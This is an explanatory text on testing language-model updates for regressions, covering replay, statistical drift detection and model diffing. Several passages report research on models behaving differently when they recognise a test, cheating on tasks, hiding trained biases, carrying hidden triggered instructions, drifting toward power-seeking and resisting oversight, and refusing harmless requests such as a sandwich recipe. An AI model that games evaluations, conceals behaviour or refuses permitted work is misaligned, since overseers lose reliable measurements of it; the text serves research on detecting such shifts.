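*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that have to learn new categories. New categories crowd the old ones, so the new model may misclassify a picture that the old model classified correctly, an error called a negative flip. During training, Ricci and colleagues gave the new categories an artificial advantage, which forced the model to learn the old ones more distinctly, and then removed that advantage. They also used both the old model and an independently trained new one as teachers. On the ImageNet benchmark, negative flips fell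 from 9.15% to about 6%. One variant achieved this with almost no change in overall error, while another increased it slightly.

A different approach, replay, mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) had a frozen copy of the old model write these examples. They used small Qwen models with up to 4 billion weights and tested them on four tasks kept out of the replay data.

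When the largest model learned a new classification task without replay, its average accuracy on the four tasks fell by 4.3 points. With replay from four other tasks, accuracy rose by 1.1 points, and the model learned the new task about as well as it did without replay. Replaying only one old task barely helped, and accuracy still fell by 4.0 points. In a separate experiment on medical questions, the largest model kept 96% of its previously correct answers on the four tasks, and the smallest kept 89%.

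When the amount of training data is fixed, replay examples take the place of new ones. Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical training examples with replay examples. The largest loss on any of the four tasks fell from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.2 to 0.5 points.

Smaller training steps sometimes preserved more of a model's correct answers without reducing its gains on the new task. In one comparison, a model trained with very small steps gained 12.0 points on the new task and kept 97% of its correct answers. With steps 30 times larger, it gained 9.7 points and kept 82%. A developer should therefore try adjusting the step size before adding anything more complicated.

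Another option is to average the weights of the old and new models, a method *RAGFlip* attributes to Schumann and colleagues. But Harmon (2025) found in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) teaches a model to abstain from unanswerable questions, with an explicit limit on how many correct answers to answerable questions it may lose. It uses separate data to set how readily the system replaces an answer with an abstention. This resembles a change declaration in which more abstention is the intended change and the limit on lost answers defines what must stay the same.

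A developer could also keep the old version running and send it the requests on which the new one is likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tested ways to predict these failures on five updates within open model families. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often on harder math and code.

Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on 164 coding problems, or about three problems. In the other two, the old model's mistakes offset most or all of the benefit. Many of these signals also require access to a model's internal probabilities, which customers of closed models usually don't have.

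None of these methods eliminates negative flips, and the language model experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones. A developer still has to test the finished version.

### What a fixed suite can't catch

A regression suite finds only the kinds of changes somebody thought to test for. GPT-4o passed its evaluations in April 2025 partly because none of them tested for sycophancy. Programmers can measure how much of their code their tests run, but Chishti and colleagues point out that nobody has an equivalent measure for prompts. A customer therefore can't tell whether 25 prompts cover most of the behavior that matters or almost none of it. Adding prompts helps, but finding changes that nobody predicted also requires a more open-ended search.

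If a developer draws its replay examples from the tasks in its regression suite, the model may keep those abilities and lose others that the suite doesn't test. The suite's coverage then looks better than it is. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on tasks they had not replayed, and a developer should likewise keep the tasks in some of its regression tests out of the replay data.

The people who maintain a suite can also weaken it. When 40 tests fail shortly before a release, the quickest fix is to declare the new answers correct. Jest's documentation warns against the habit of regenerating stored outputs instead of finding out why the tests failed. With language models, maintainers can also loosen a rubric, remove a prompt as outdated, or re-run a test until it passes. Each change may seem reasonable, but together they gradually reset the baseline for the model's behavior.

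Some expected results have to change. If version 5 is supposed to refuse fewer harmless questions, a test that requires one of those refusals is now wrong. The developer should edit the test before seeing version 5's answers, cite the declaration that authorizes the edit, and have someone outside the training team approve it. The developer should also keep the original suite and run version 5 on it. For any test that version 5 fails in the original suite but passes or skips in the edited one, the developer should record a decision that explains the difference.

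## Telling a real shift from measurement noise

A language model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so two versions will differ on some questions even if the update changed nothing. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran an unmodified model twice on 40 hard math and programming problems, and the two runs had the same outcome, right or wrong, on only 31. A developer who counts negative flips after an update should therefore also count the flips between two runs of the old version.

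Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, wrote that paper about techniques that make models cheaper to run. In October 2026 he adapted the method to safety-related behavior in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He trained two small open models on harmful advice and measured how far their behavior moved. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such reasoning phase. Kaplan calls any change in a model's tendencies drift, even one he caused on purpose. "Shift" is a more neutral word for a measured difference that nobody has yet compared with a declaration.

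### From questions to a measured shift

The study uses stems, which are questions each meant to reveal one tendency, such as whether the model would accept being stopped by its operator. Another model wrote six paraphrases of each stem so that the result would not depend on a single wording. Kaplan used 30 stems (180 questions) to test self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs, and another 30 stems to test whether it accepts human oversight. He also used 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without paraphrases.

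A separate language model, the judge, sorted the replies into categories, one of which counted as aligned. For self-interest, the categories were seeking the extra resource, declining it and hedging, and only declining counted as aligned. The shift is the difference between two versions' rates of aligned replies, in percentage points.

Kaplan compared the two versions on the same questions, so that an unusually difficult question affected both. To estimate the uncertainty, Kaplan drew 30 question stems at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculated the shift. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gave the 95% interval. Each draw kept a stem's six paraphrases together because they are not independent evidence. In some comparisons, the similarity between paraphrases tripled the variance.

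For the null test, every version answered every question twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. Across the 40 configurations Kaplan tested, the measured difference on self-interest was typically about 3 points, but the average was only 0.6 because positive and negative differences mostly canceled. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. An overseer who treated every 3-point difference as drift would have reported drift in many unchanged models.

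A null test can also reveal faults in the testing setup. In his earlier paper, Kaplan included a technique in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. In theory, this doesn't change the full model's probabilities, so any loss of quality had to come from a mistake in the setup, and the check exposed two. In the drift study, readings of the same model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so a developer should run both versions on the same instance.

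Kaplan also had to show that the method would detect a real shift. He fine-tuned each model on the same 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all while keeping the amount of training constant. With reasoning on, the Qwen version trained only on harmful answers was aligned on self-interest 12 points less often than the version trained only on correct ones (95% interval 8 to 17).

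### How small a shift a test can detect

When the judge scored 600 replies a second time, it gave 98.5% the same label. On self-interest, the judge contributed 2 to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and the models' randomness contributed most of the rest. A developer with a limited budget would therefore gain more from writing new questions than from paying for a better judge.

The number of questions determines the minimum detectable drift, the smallest true shift that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. It depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured shift. A shift counts as statistically significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a true shift to pass that line 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors away:

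minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

In one comparison with Qwen's reasoning off, 30 stems gave a minimum detectable drift of 8 points, so the standard error was 8 / 2.8, or about 2.9 points. Detecting a shift of 4 points would require half that standard error. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so the developer would need four times as many:

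30 × (8 / 4)² = 120 stems

Even then, the test would miss one in five shifts of exactly 4 points. A developer who wanted to miss only one in 20 would need about 200 stems.

The smallest shift a test can detect also depends on the model's baseline behavior. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, and its answers varied so little that 30 stems could detect a shift of about 3 points. With reasoning off, it was aligned about 85% of the time, and Llama about 63%. For these, the smallest shift the same test could detect was 6.5 to 11 points. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a release board that relied on them could easily miss a serious loss of refusals.

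Detecting a change in a rare behavior takes far more data. Suppose a model's rate of misaligned replies rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Kaplan estimates that telling these rates apart with 80% probability takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Samples of that size would contain about 16 misaligned replies from the old version and 36 from the new one. Many published misalignment rates are below 1%, and one well-known evaluation has only eight questions. Asking each question a thousand times gives a precise result for those eight but reveals little about how the model would answer others.

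### What "no change" can mean

"No change detected" means only that the interval around the measured shift includes zero. A small, noisy test will often give that result even if the model has changed considerably. "No change larger than 3 points" is a stronger claim because the whole interval has to lie within 3 points of zero.

Kaplan reports an equivalence bound for each comparison in which he found no shift. The bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. (He uses 90% because the claim involves two tests, one for a rise and one for a fall, each at the 5% level.) Here are three of his self-interest results, in percentage points:

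| Comparison | Measured shift | 90% interval | What the data support |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful training against correct advice only | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | No change larger than 2.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful training against correct advice only | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | No change larger than 9.2 |
| Llama: correct advice only against no extra training | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | No change larger than 8.6 |

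The 4.7-point fall is probably real, because the shift grew steadily as Kaplan raised the harmful share. An overseer could still describe all three results as "no significant change".

A change can also be detectable but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, treats scores in the two languages as equivalent if they are within 10 points. Four models had statistically detectable gaps, but none was larger than 4.8 points.

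The same arithmetic shows that the 4,000 conversations in the example change declaration are too few to check its limit, which allows sycophancy to rise by at most 1 point from 9%. If the two versions make unrelated mistakes, the standard error of the difference is about 0.64 points. Even if version 5 also scored 9%, the upper end of the 90% interval would be about 1.05 points, so the company could not rule out a rise of more than 1 point. It would need about 10,000 conversations to give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing. Pairing reduces this number if both versions tend to fail in the same conversations, and the company can estimate the reduction from a pilot.

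### How reasoning can hide a shift

Kaplan's most surprising result came from turning off Qwen's reasoning. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each fine-tuned model's aligned rate on self-interest and that of the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
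| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

When 75% of the training data was harmful, Qwen moved by about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off. On medical questions that Kaplan had kept out of training, the same weights answered 2% harmfully with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

A small amount of reasoning was enough to hide most of the shift. In a separate experiment with the 75% version, the shift was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points when the model could reason for up to 256 tokens, which was usually too few for it to finish. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots may also have had an effect, but a much smaller one.

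Kaplan suggests several explanations. The harmful examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how Qwen answers directly. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the model's earlier safety training. Reasoning also brings every version close to 100% aligned, which leaves less room for differences, but that can't account for a 30-point shift. Kaplan found little sign that the model was concealing bad intentions, since fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

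A safety test therefore covers only the reasoning setting the tester used. But developers adjust this setting to save time and money, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026. There is no evidence that this change exposed a hidden shift, but a developer that has tested only the higher setting can't rule one out. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

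Testers should also report what they did with replies that ran out of tokens. In his main experiments, Kaplan discarded these and asked again. A later experiment suggested that the longest reasoning contained more of the shift, so discarding it probably made the model look better.

### Comparing harmful training with harmless training

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can change a model. After training only on correct medical advice, Llama refused harmful requests 19 points less often than before, and Qwen with reasoning off refused them 31 points less often. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and used only 35 requests, but earlier researchers had also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals.

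He therefore compared each harmfully trained model with a matched control, a copy trained on correct answers to the same questions. With reasoning on, the original Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests, the matched control 79%, and the version trained only on harmful advice 62%. Training on correct answers alone lowered the refusal rate by about 9 points, so the harmful content accounts for roughly 16 points of the 25-point fall. Without the control, it would have appeared to account for all 25.

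A developer can test a suspicious dataset the same way, by training one copy of the model on it and another, the control, on the same amount of harmless data. But the control can't replace a comparison with the version people already use, because customers would experience the full 25-point fall whatever caused it. A control that now answers many requests it used to refuse is also a poor standard of safety.

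Kaplan also needed the control to interpret readings from inside the models. He used published software that finds patterns of internal activity associated with traits such as power-seeking and measures how far training has moved a model along them. In Qwen with 75% harmful training, the power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way toward its value in the all-harmful version, and the shift in behavior with reasoning off had also reached 71% of its maximum.

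These readings showed that training had changed the model, but not whether the change was harmful. In Qwen, the harmful content changed the power-seeking reading only about half as much as training on correct advice did, yet correct advice did not worsen the model's behavior on self-interest. Readings from training runs that differed only in their random starting points varied by up to about 20% of the full shift. Taking the readings also requires access to the weights.

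Kaplan tested only two models, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters. He created the shifts deliberately rather than testing a real provider update, and he asked chat questions instead of giving the models tasks with tools. He designed the study alone, and an AI assistant did much of the checking of the judge's labels. He chose ±5 points as a reference for "no effect" while planning the experiments but didn't commit to it as a formal bound before measuring. Null tests and equivalence bounds are standard statistical methods and should work for any model, but nobody knows whether reasoning hides as much in today's leading models.

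### Testing many behaviors at once

A test with a 5% false alarm rate will raise about 10 false alarms if a developer uses it on 200 behaviors that haven't changed. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives each behavior a threshold of 0.025%. This limits false alarms but makes real shifts harder to detect. The minimum detectable drift rises from 2.8 to about 4.5 standard errors, and a developer needs about 2.6 times as many questions to restore the original sensitivity. *NOLLI* uses Holm's method, which applies this strictest threshold only to the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the others.

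Another remedy is to test many behaviors, then use new questions to retest those that seem to have changed. Kaplan first tested seven kinds of behavior and found the largest falls in self-interest and acceptance of oversight. When he retested these two with new question stems, the estimated fall in self-interest shrank from about 18 points to 12. Some shrinkage is normal because chance has often inflated the estimates for behaviors selected for their large effects.

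Averaging all the behaviors into one score avoids the multiple-testing problem but can hide a real change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average across all seven behaviors fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise.

If an update has to pass every test, it can fail by chance even when the model's behavior hasn't changed. An unchanged model with a 95% chance of passing each of 200 equivalence tests will fail about 10 of them. The developer needs to decide how to handle such failures before seeing the results, for example by repeating each failed test once with new questions.

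### When the judge changes too

An imperfect judge can still measure a change. If it is too lenient by the same amount with both versions, the error cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. This is why Kaplan argues that a judge can be less capable than the model it tests, provided it understands the behavior well enough to rate it.

The errors no longer cancel if the judge changes between measurements, which can easily happen when the judge is a language model behind an alias. In Kaplan's earlier paper, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the tested techniques in the same order, but their ratings differed by a constant 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. That is more than the 0.3 points Kaplan had chosen as the smallest difference of practical interest. If a developer had scored version 4 with one judge and version 5 with the other, the switch alone could have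 looked like a meaningful change in quality.

Developers can avoid mistaking a change in the judge for a change in the model by using a fixed snapshot as the judge and keeping every reply. When the judge's provider retires that snapshot, they can have a new judge score the stored replies from both versions of the model.

Even a fixed judge may favor one model version over another, for example if it prefers the newer one's style. *The Wording Effect* (2026), which measures how rewording questions changes benchmark scores, warns about a similar bias. Replacing its AI judges changed the results only slightly, which shows that the judges agree with one another, but they may still disagree with people.

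A judge's total can also be close to correct only because its false alarms and misses offset each other. In *DART* (2026), an AI judge and two human annotators looked for harmful drift in 200 cases. The judge flagged 97 and the humans 102, but 15 of the judge's cases were false alarms and it missed 20 the humans found. If an update increased the kind of harm the judge tends to miss, the judge's total would diverge from the humans' as well. A null test can't reveal this because it compares a version only with itself, so people should check a sample of replies from both versions.

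### Models that recognize tests

Some models behave differently when they recognize a test, which can distort a comparison even if the questions and the judge stay the same. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Each model's score was how often it would rank a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three families of closed models, the newest scored highest. Because the study asked the question directly, the scores measure what models can recognize, not what they notice unprompted or act on.

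An update that makes a model better at recognizing tests could change its behavior in tests without changing how it treats users. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task on which they could cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line therefore doubled the gap between the versions, from 23 percentage points to 46. This shows how much the measured effect of an update can depend on a single sentence, though the work took only a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

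Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured had a large effect, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting its behavior in opposite directions. The line in peralice's experiment also gave a hint of the test's purpose, which may be partly why it worked.

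Developers publish more about how often models recognize tests than about how this affects their behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic linked test recognition to a choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. It had given more information about the effect in Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one of that model's internal representations of being tested moderately increased misbehavior. Ordinary tests had therefore probably made the model look somewhat better than it was.

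A series of comparisons between models can also end when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic had reported results from the same set of extreme scenarios, such as blackmail, for several models. It withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested, and Anthropic no longer trusted the scenarios to represent real behavior (quoted in Willison, 2025).

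Kaplan's questions also looked like tests to AI judges, who rated them 6 out of 7 on average for this. But answers to the self-interest stems that looked most like tests didn't shift more or less than answers to the others, so models recognizing a test probably doesn't explain his results. He did not study models that hide a shift on purpose.

An overseer can run both versions with and without a notice about testing, and compare how much the notice changes each version's behavior. A developer can also replay real conversations, which should be harder to recognize as tests because real users wrote them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI uses recent user conversations, with identifying details removed, to simulate how a new model would behave after release. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such conversations,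 because they are private.

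## Searching for changes nobody predicted

Every test described so far measures a behavior that somebody chose in advance. OpenAI, for example, counted goblins only after a researcher happened to notice them. Model diffing instead compares the two versions of a model and lists differences without anyone having to predict them.

The name "model diffing" comes from the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of code changed. The GreaterWrong wiki page *Model Diffing* traces the phrase to a post about the views of researcher Chris Olah, who later helped popularize it at Anthropic.

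Model diffing is less reliable than a software diff, which shows every line that changed. Researchers who compare models work from a sample of answers or an approximate description of the models' internals, so they can miss real changes and report false ones.

### Comparing answers statistically

The simplest approach is to give both versions the same prompts and have another language model describe how the answers differ. But that model will usually find something to say, even about two sets of answers from the same source. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, therefore test each description on answers that its author never saw. Their method has five steps:

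1. Group the prompts by topic, so that each comparison covers similar requests.
2. Collect answers to every prompt from both models. Set some prompts aside for testing, along with all the answers to them.
3. Show a strong language model 20 pairs of answers from one group, and ask it to describe in at most 100 words how the two models differ.
4. Give a cheaper model that description and one of the answers set aside, without revealing which model wrote it. The cheaper model scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
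5. Check whether the scores separate the two models better than chance would, and correct for the number of descriptions tested.

The AUC measures separation as the probability that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random answer from the changed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is more lenient than dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported. With 135 descriptions, the threshold is 5% / 135 for the most convincing one, twice that for the next, and so on. If 108 pass, the weakest of them only has to meet a threshold of 108/135 × 5%, or 4%. On average, at most about 5 of the 108 should be false. This suits an open-ended search, because an overseer can rule out five false leads by following them up but wouldn't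 know to investigate a real change left off the list.

The threshold also determines how common a change must be before the method can confirm it. For N test answers, split equally between the models, the smallest AUC that passes is roughly

0.5 + z / √(3N)

where z is the number of standard errors that the threshold requires. At 4%, z is 1.75, so 120 answers give a minimum of about 0.59. Now suppose a new behavior appears in a share p of the changed model's answers and never in the original's, and the answers are otherwise alike. Even a perfect scorer can only reach an AUC of 0.5 + p/2. To get to 0.59, the behavior has to appear in about 18% of the answers in its group. A behavior that appears in 1% of them gives at most 0.505, which is indistinguishable from noise at this sample size.

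Pope and colleagues first tested the method on differences they had introduced themselves. They instructed a small Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They repeated this four times for each persona, and in every run at least one description matched the persona, which was their criterion for success. They considered only descriptions from prompts about other personas, so that the topic couldn't reveal the answer. On average, 65% of the prompt groups led to a matching description.

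This was a fairly easy test. The researchers had picked personas concrete enough to show up in ordinary text, and the average AUC was 0.94, so the persona must have affected most of the answers. Real side effects are often subtler.

They then studied three small open models that researchers had modified for other reasons. In reasoning distillation, a Llama model learned from the written reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. For knowledge editing, they changed ten facts directly in another Llama model's weights. In unlearning, researchers had trained an older Llama model to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed in three runs:

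| Modification | Statements about personality and values (135 groups) | Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia (50 groups) | Questions about common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

On the personality statements, retraining on a large body of reasoning produced many more changes than editing ten facts, as expected. On the unfinished sentences, editing the facts produced more. The number of changes found therefore depends on the prompts as well as the models, and an overseer shouldn't use it to rank updates by size. The researchers also used 200 test answers for each description of the edited model but only 120 for the distilled one, which made small differences easier to confirm in the edited model.

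The edited model shows why it is worth searching for unpredicted changes. One of the ten edited facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. After the edit, the model often strayed into Albanian, Belarusian or Soviet politics and described entertainers as political figures. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. Yet when Pope and colleagues scored the personality statements conventionally, by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", the model appeared almost unchanged.

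Detecting a change in the unlearned model depended on choosing the right prompts. An overseer who used only the personality statements would have found nothing. On the unfinished sentences, the model left more blanks and made more factual errors, although the effect was mild.

Proposing and testing a description cost about 9 cents, so 135 of them cost around $12, plus the cost of generating tens of thousands of answers. The descriptions need careful reading because they tend to combine several differences, and a description can pass the test by helping to tell the models apart even if one of its clauses is wrong. The answers were short (at most 112 tokens) and came from single exchanges, so the search would have missed a change that appears only late in a long conversation.

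### A simpler method and two Gemini versions

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a search like this needs specialized tools. Their simple method gives both models 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar ones, and a language model summarizes each group in a sentence.

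They compared this with a feature-based method, in which a separate "reader" model processes both sets of answers. A trained tool breaks the reader's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts. The method reports the features that occur much more often in one model's answers than in the other's. It needs access to the reader's internals but not to those of the models being compared, so it too works on models that are available only through an interface.

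The two methods performed about equally well and differed mainly in how they described changes. When one Gemini model started using more tables, the simple method reported that the model used tables to organize information, while the feature-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. The first description is more useful to an overseer, though someone whose software failed to read the model's output might prefer the second.

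The table finding came from comparing the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview release. Kempf and colleagues confirmed it by counting the answers with tables, whose share rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The share with equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had not documented either change. Neither is dangerous, but a customer whose product displays plain text would have wanted to know about them.

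Kempf and colleagues also score each finding in a way that works better for rare changes. On 500 new prompts, they measure how often the described behavior appears, and how often it is the predicted model that shows it. One of their test models had learned to give risky financial advice. The finding that it gave harmful advice applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), but in all 17 the behavior appeared in the predicted model. That would happen by luck less than once in 100,000 tries. An AUC computed over all 500 answers would have been close to chance, because most of the prompts didn't bring out the behavior.

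### Letting an agent investigate

A fixed set of prompts limits both methods. In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a "diffing agent", a language model that writes its own prompts and follows up on the answers. It has up to ten turns and can request up to five answers per prompt from each model. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical, look for evidence against its own ideas, and report no difference if none of those ideas holds up.

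The team ran 50 investigations for each pair of models, each starting from a different seed, an ordinary request such as a haiku about a rainy Monday. When both models were the same, the agent seldom reported a difference. This applies the null test from the previous section to an open-ended search. Any overseer who uses such an agent should repeat the test, because the result may not carry over to other models or instructions. The agent's statistics are also informal. It is only instructed to apply a 5% threshold, whereas Pope and colleagues calculate whether a difference passes one, and it judges its own ideas. The team expects that having separate agents propose and check differences would reduce false alarms.

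To see what the agent could find, the team gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition. The behaviors were answering in French, avoiding the letter "e", and using British English. The triggers ranged from common to rare among the 50 seeds:

| Trigger in the prompt | Seeds that contained it |
|---|---:|
| Written in English | 50 |
| Under 30 words | 50 |
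| A direct command | 34 |
| A number or digit | 22 |
| Quotation marks for emphasis | 6 |
| An animal | 4 |
| A spelling error | 0 |

The agent often solved the problem fully or in part. In one run, it worked out that the altered model answered in French when a prompt was shorter than about 175 characters, which is close to the actual limit of 30 words. But it was better at identifying behaviors than triggers. An overseer who knows the new behavior but not its trigger can't tell which users are affected or write a regression test that reliably reproduces the problem.

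Access to the old version also helped. With subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer or a different indentation style in Python code, the diffing agent almost always did better than a similar agent that could question only the altered model. In one case, the altered model changed its indentation whenever a prompt mentioned an animal. The diffing agent noticed the new indentation but not that mentions of animals triggered it. The agent without access to the old version reported that the model kept naming fictional dogs and cats Barnaby, which may well be true, but nothing suggests that the alteration caused it.

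The team then compared real Gemini models and had another model choose the most interesting of nearly 50 findings for each pair. Some of them bear on safety:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide and crisis helplines when it refused requests about weapons or violence. Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user mentioned self-harm.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused all potentially unsafe requests with a stock phrase. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied, and explained itself more fully when it refused.
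- Gemini 3 Flash always wrote exactly as many words as the user asked for, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed. But when asked for a story about someone brave in a given profession, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a male hero and often called him Elias Thorne.

These findings held up when the team spot-checked them. It's hard to imagine anyone putting Elias Thorne in a test suite beforehand.

The agent did worse on a version of Google's open Gemma 2 model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman, for example when the user asked what to wear to a wedding. The agent never found this assumption. It reported that the trained model gave shorter answers with less formatting and no longer mentioned being an AI in safety-critical conversations. The differences the team checked were real. The team attributes the miss to the test model, which had changed in more noticeable ways than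 its makers intended.

That is a fair defense of the agent's accuracy, but an overseer would still have missed the hidden assumption. The agent's design may be partly responsible. Each run stops once the agent has confirmed one difference, so a few obvious changes can use up most of the 50 runs. Kempf and colleagues missed the same assumption with both of their methods. They found that few of their prompts gave the model an occasion to reveal the assumption, and that the model rarely revealed it even on those prompts.

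### Comparing next-token scores

An overseer with more access can look for changes too small to show up in the answers. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same ordinary web text and subtract one set of scores from the other:

Δ(token) = logit(fine-tuned) − logit(original)

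A model trained on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in text about something else. One way to find such changes is to list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position in the text, then count which tokens appear on these lists most often. The suggested sample is the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages, which gives 30,000 positions.

They tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 strange biases and then to hide them. One bias was to put chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. The tokens raised most often included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language involved in another bias. The list contained clues to at least a third of the 52 biases. When they ran the models on Spanish or multilingual text, words for colors appeared, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

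However, Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases when they matched the tokens to it. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would know where to start asking questions but not what was wrong, and a token such as "math" could fit almost anything. The method also requires that both models divide text into the same tokens, and it needs the full set of scores, which customers of closed models usually can't see.

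### Looking inside both models

The most ambitious methods compare the models' internal activity. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer works on. Researchers assume that many concepts correspond to particular directions in these numbers, which they call features. They can train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns a dictionary of features from which it can rebuild any set of activations using only a few entries at a time. (The reader model in Kempf's experiments had one of these.)

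A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced at Anthropic, learns one dictionary for two models. Each entry has a direction in model A and a direction in model B, and the tool has to rebuild the activations of both. Researchers can then compare how strongly an entry contributes to each model:

R = (strength in A) / (strength in A + strength in B)

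An R near 0.5 means the models share the feature. An R near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to A, and an R near 0 means it belongs almost entirely to B.

This design is biased against finding differences. An entry that helps to rebuild both models reduces the total error more than one that helps with only one of them, so training favors shared features. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares an ordinary crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that must give a translation for every word. Such a dictionary would list the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", and a reader would not learn that English has no equivalent.

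Jiralerspong and Bricken solved this by dividing the dictionary into three parts, one for shared features and one for each model's own features. Features in A's part can't help rebuild B, so training doesn't push them to become shared. In an artificial test where the researchers knew the right answers, this design recovered more of the features unique to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, though usually with more false alarms.

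They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of two open models, and tested promising features by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The model normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it answered more truthfully when they weakened the feature and produced propaganda when they strengthened it. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B they found a feature for American exceptionalism.

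In a second comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because it might be copyrighted. This is the best evidence that the method can find unexpected features, since they hadn't known about this one, while earlier research had led them to expect the political features.

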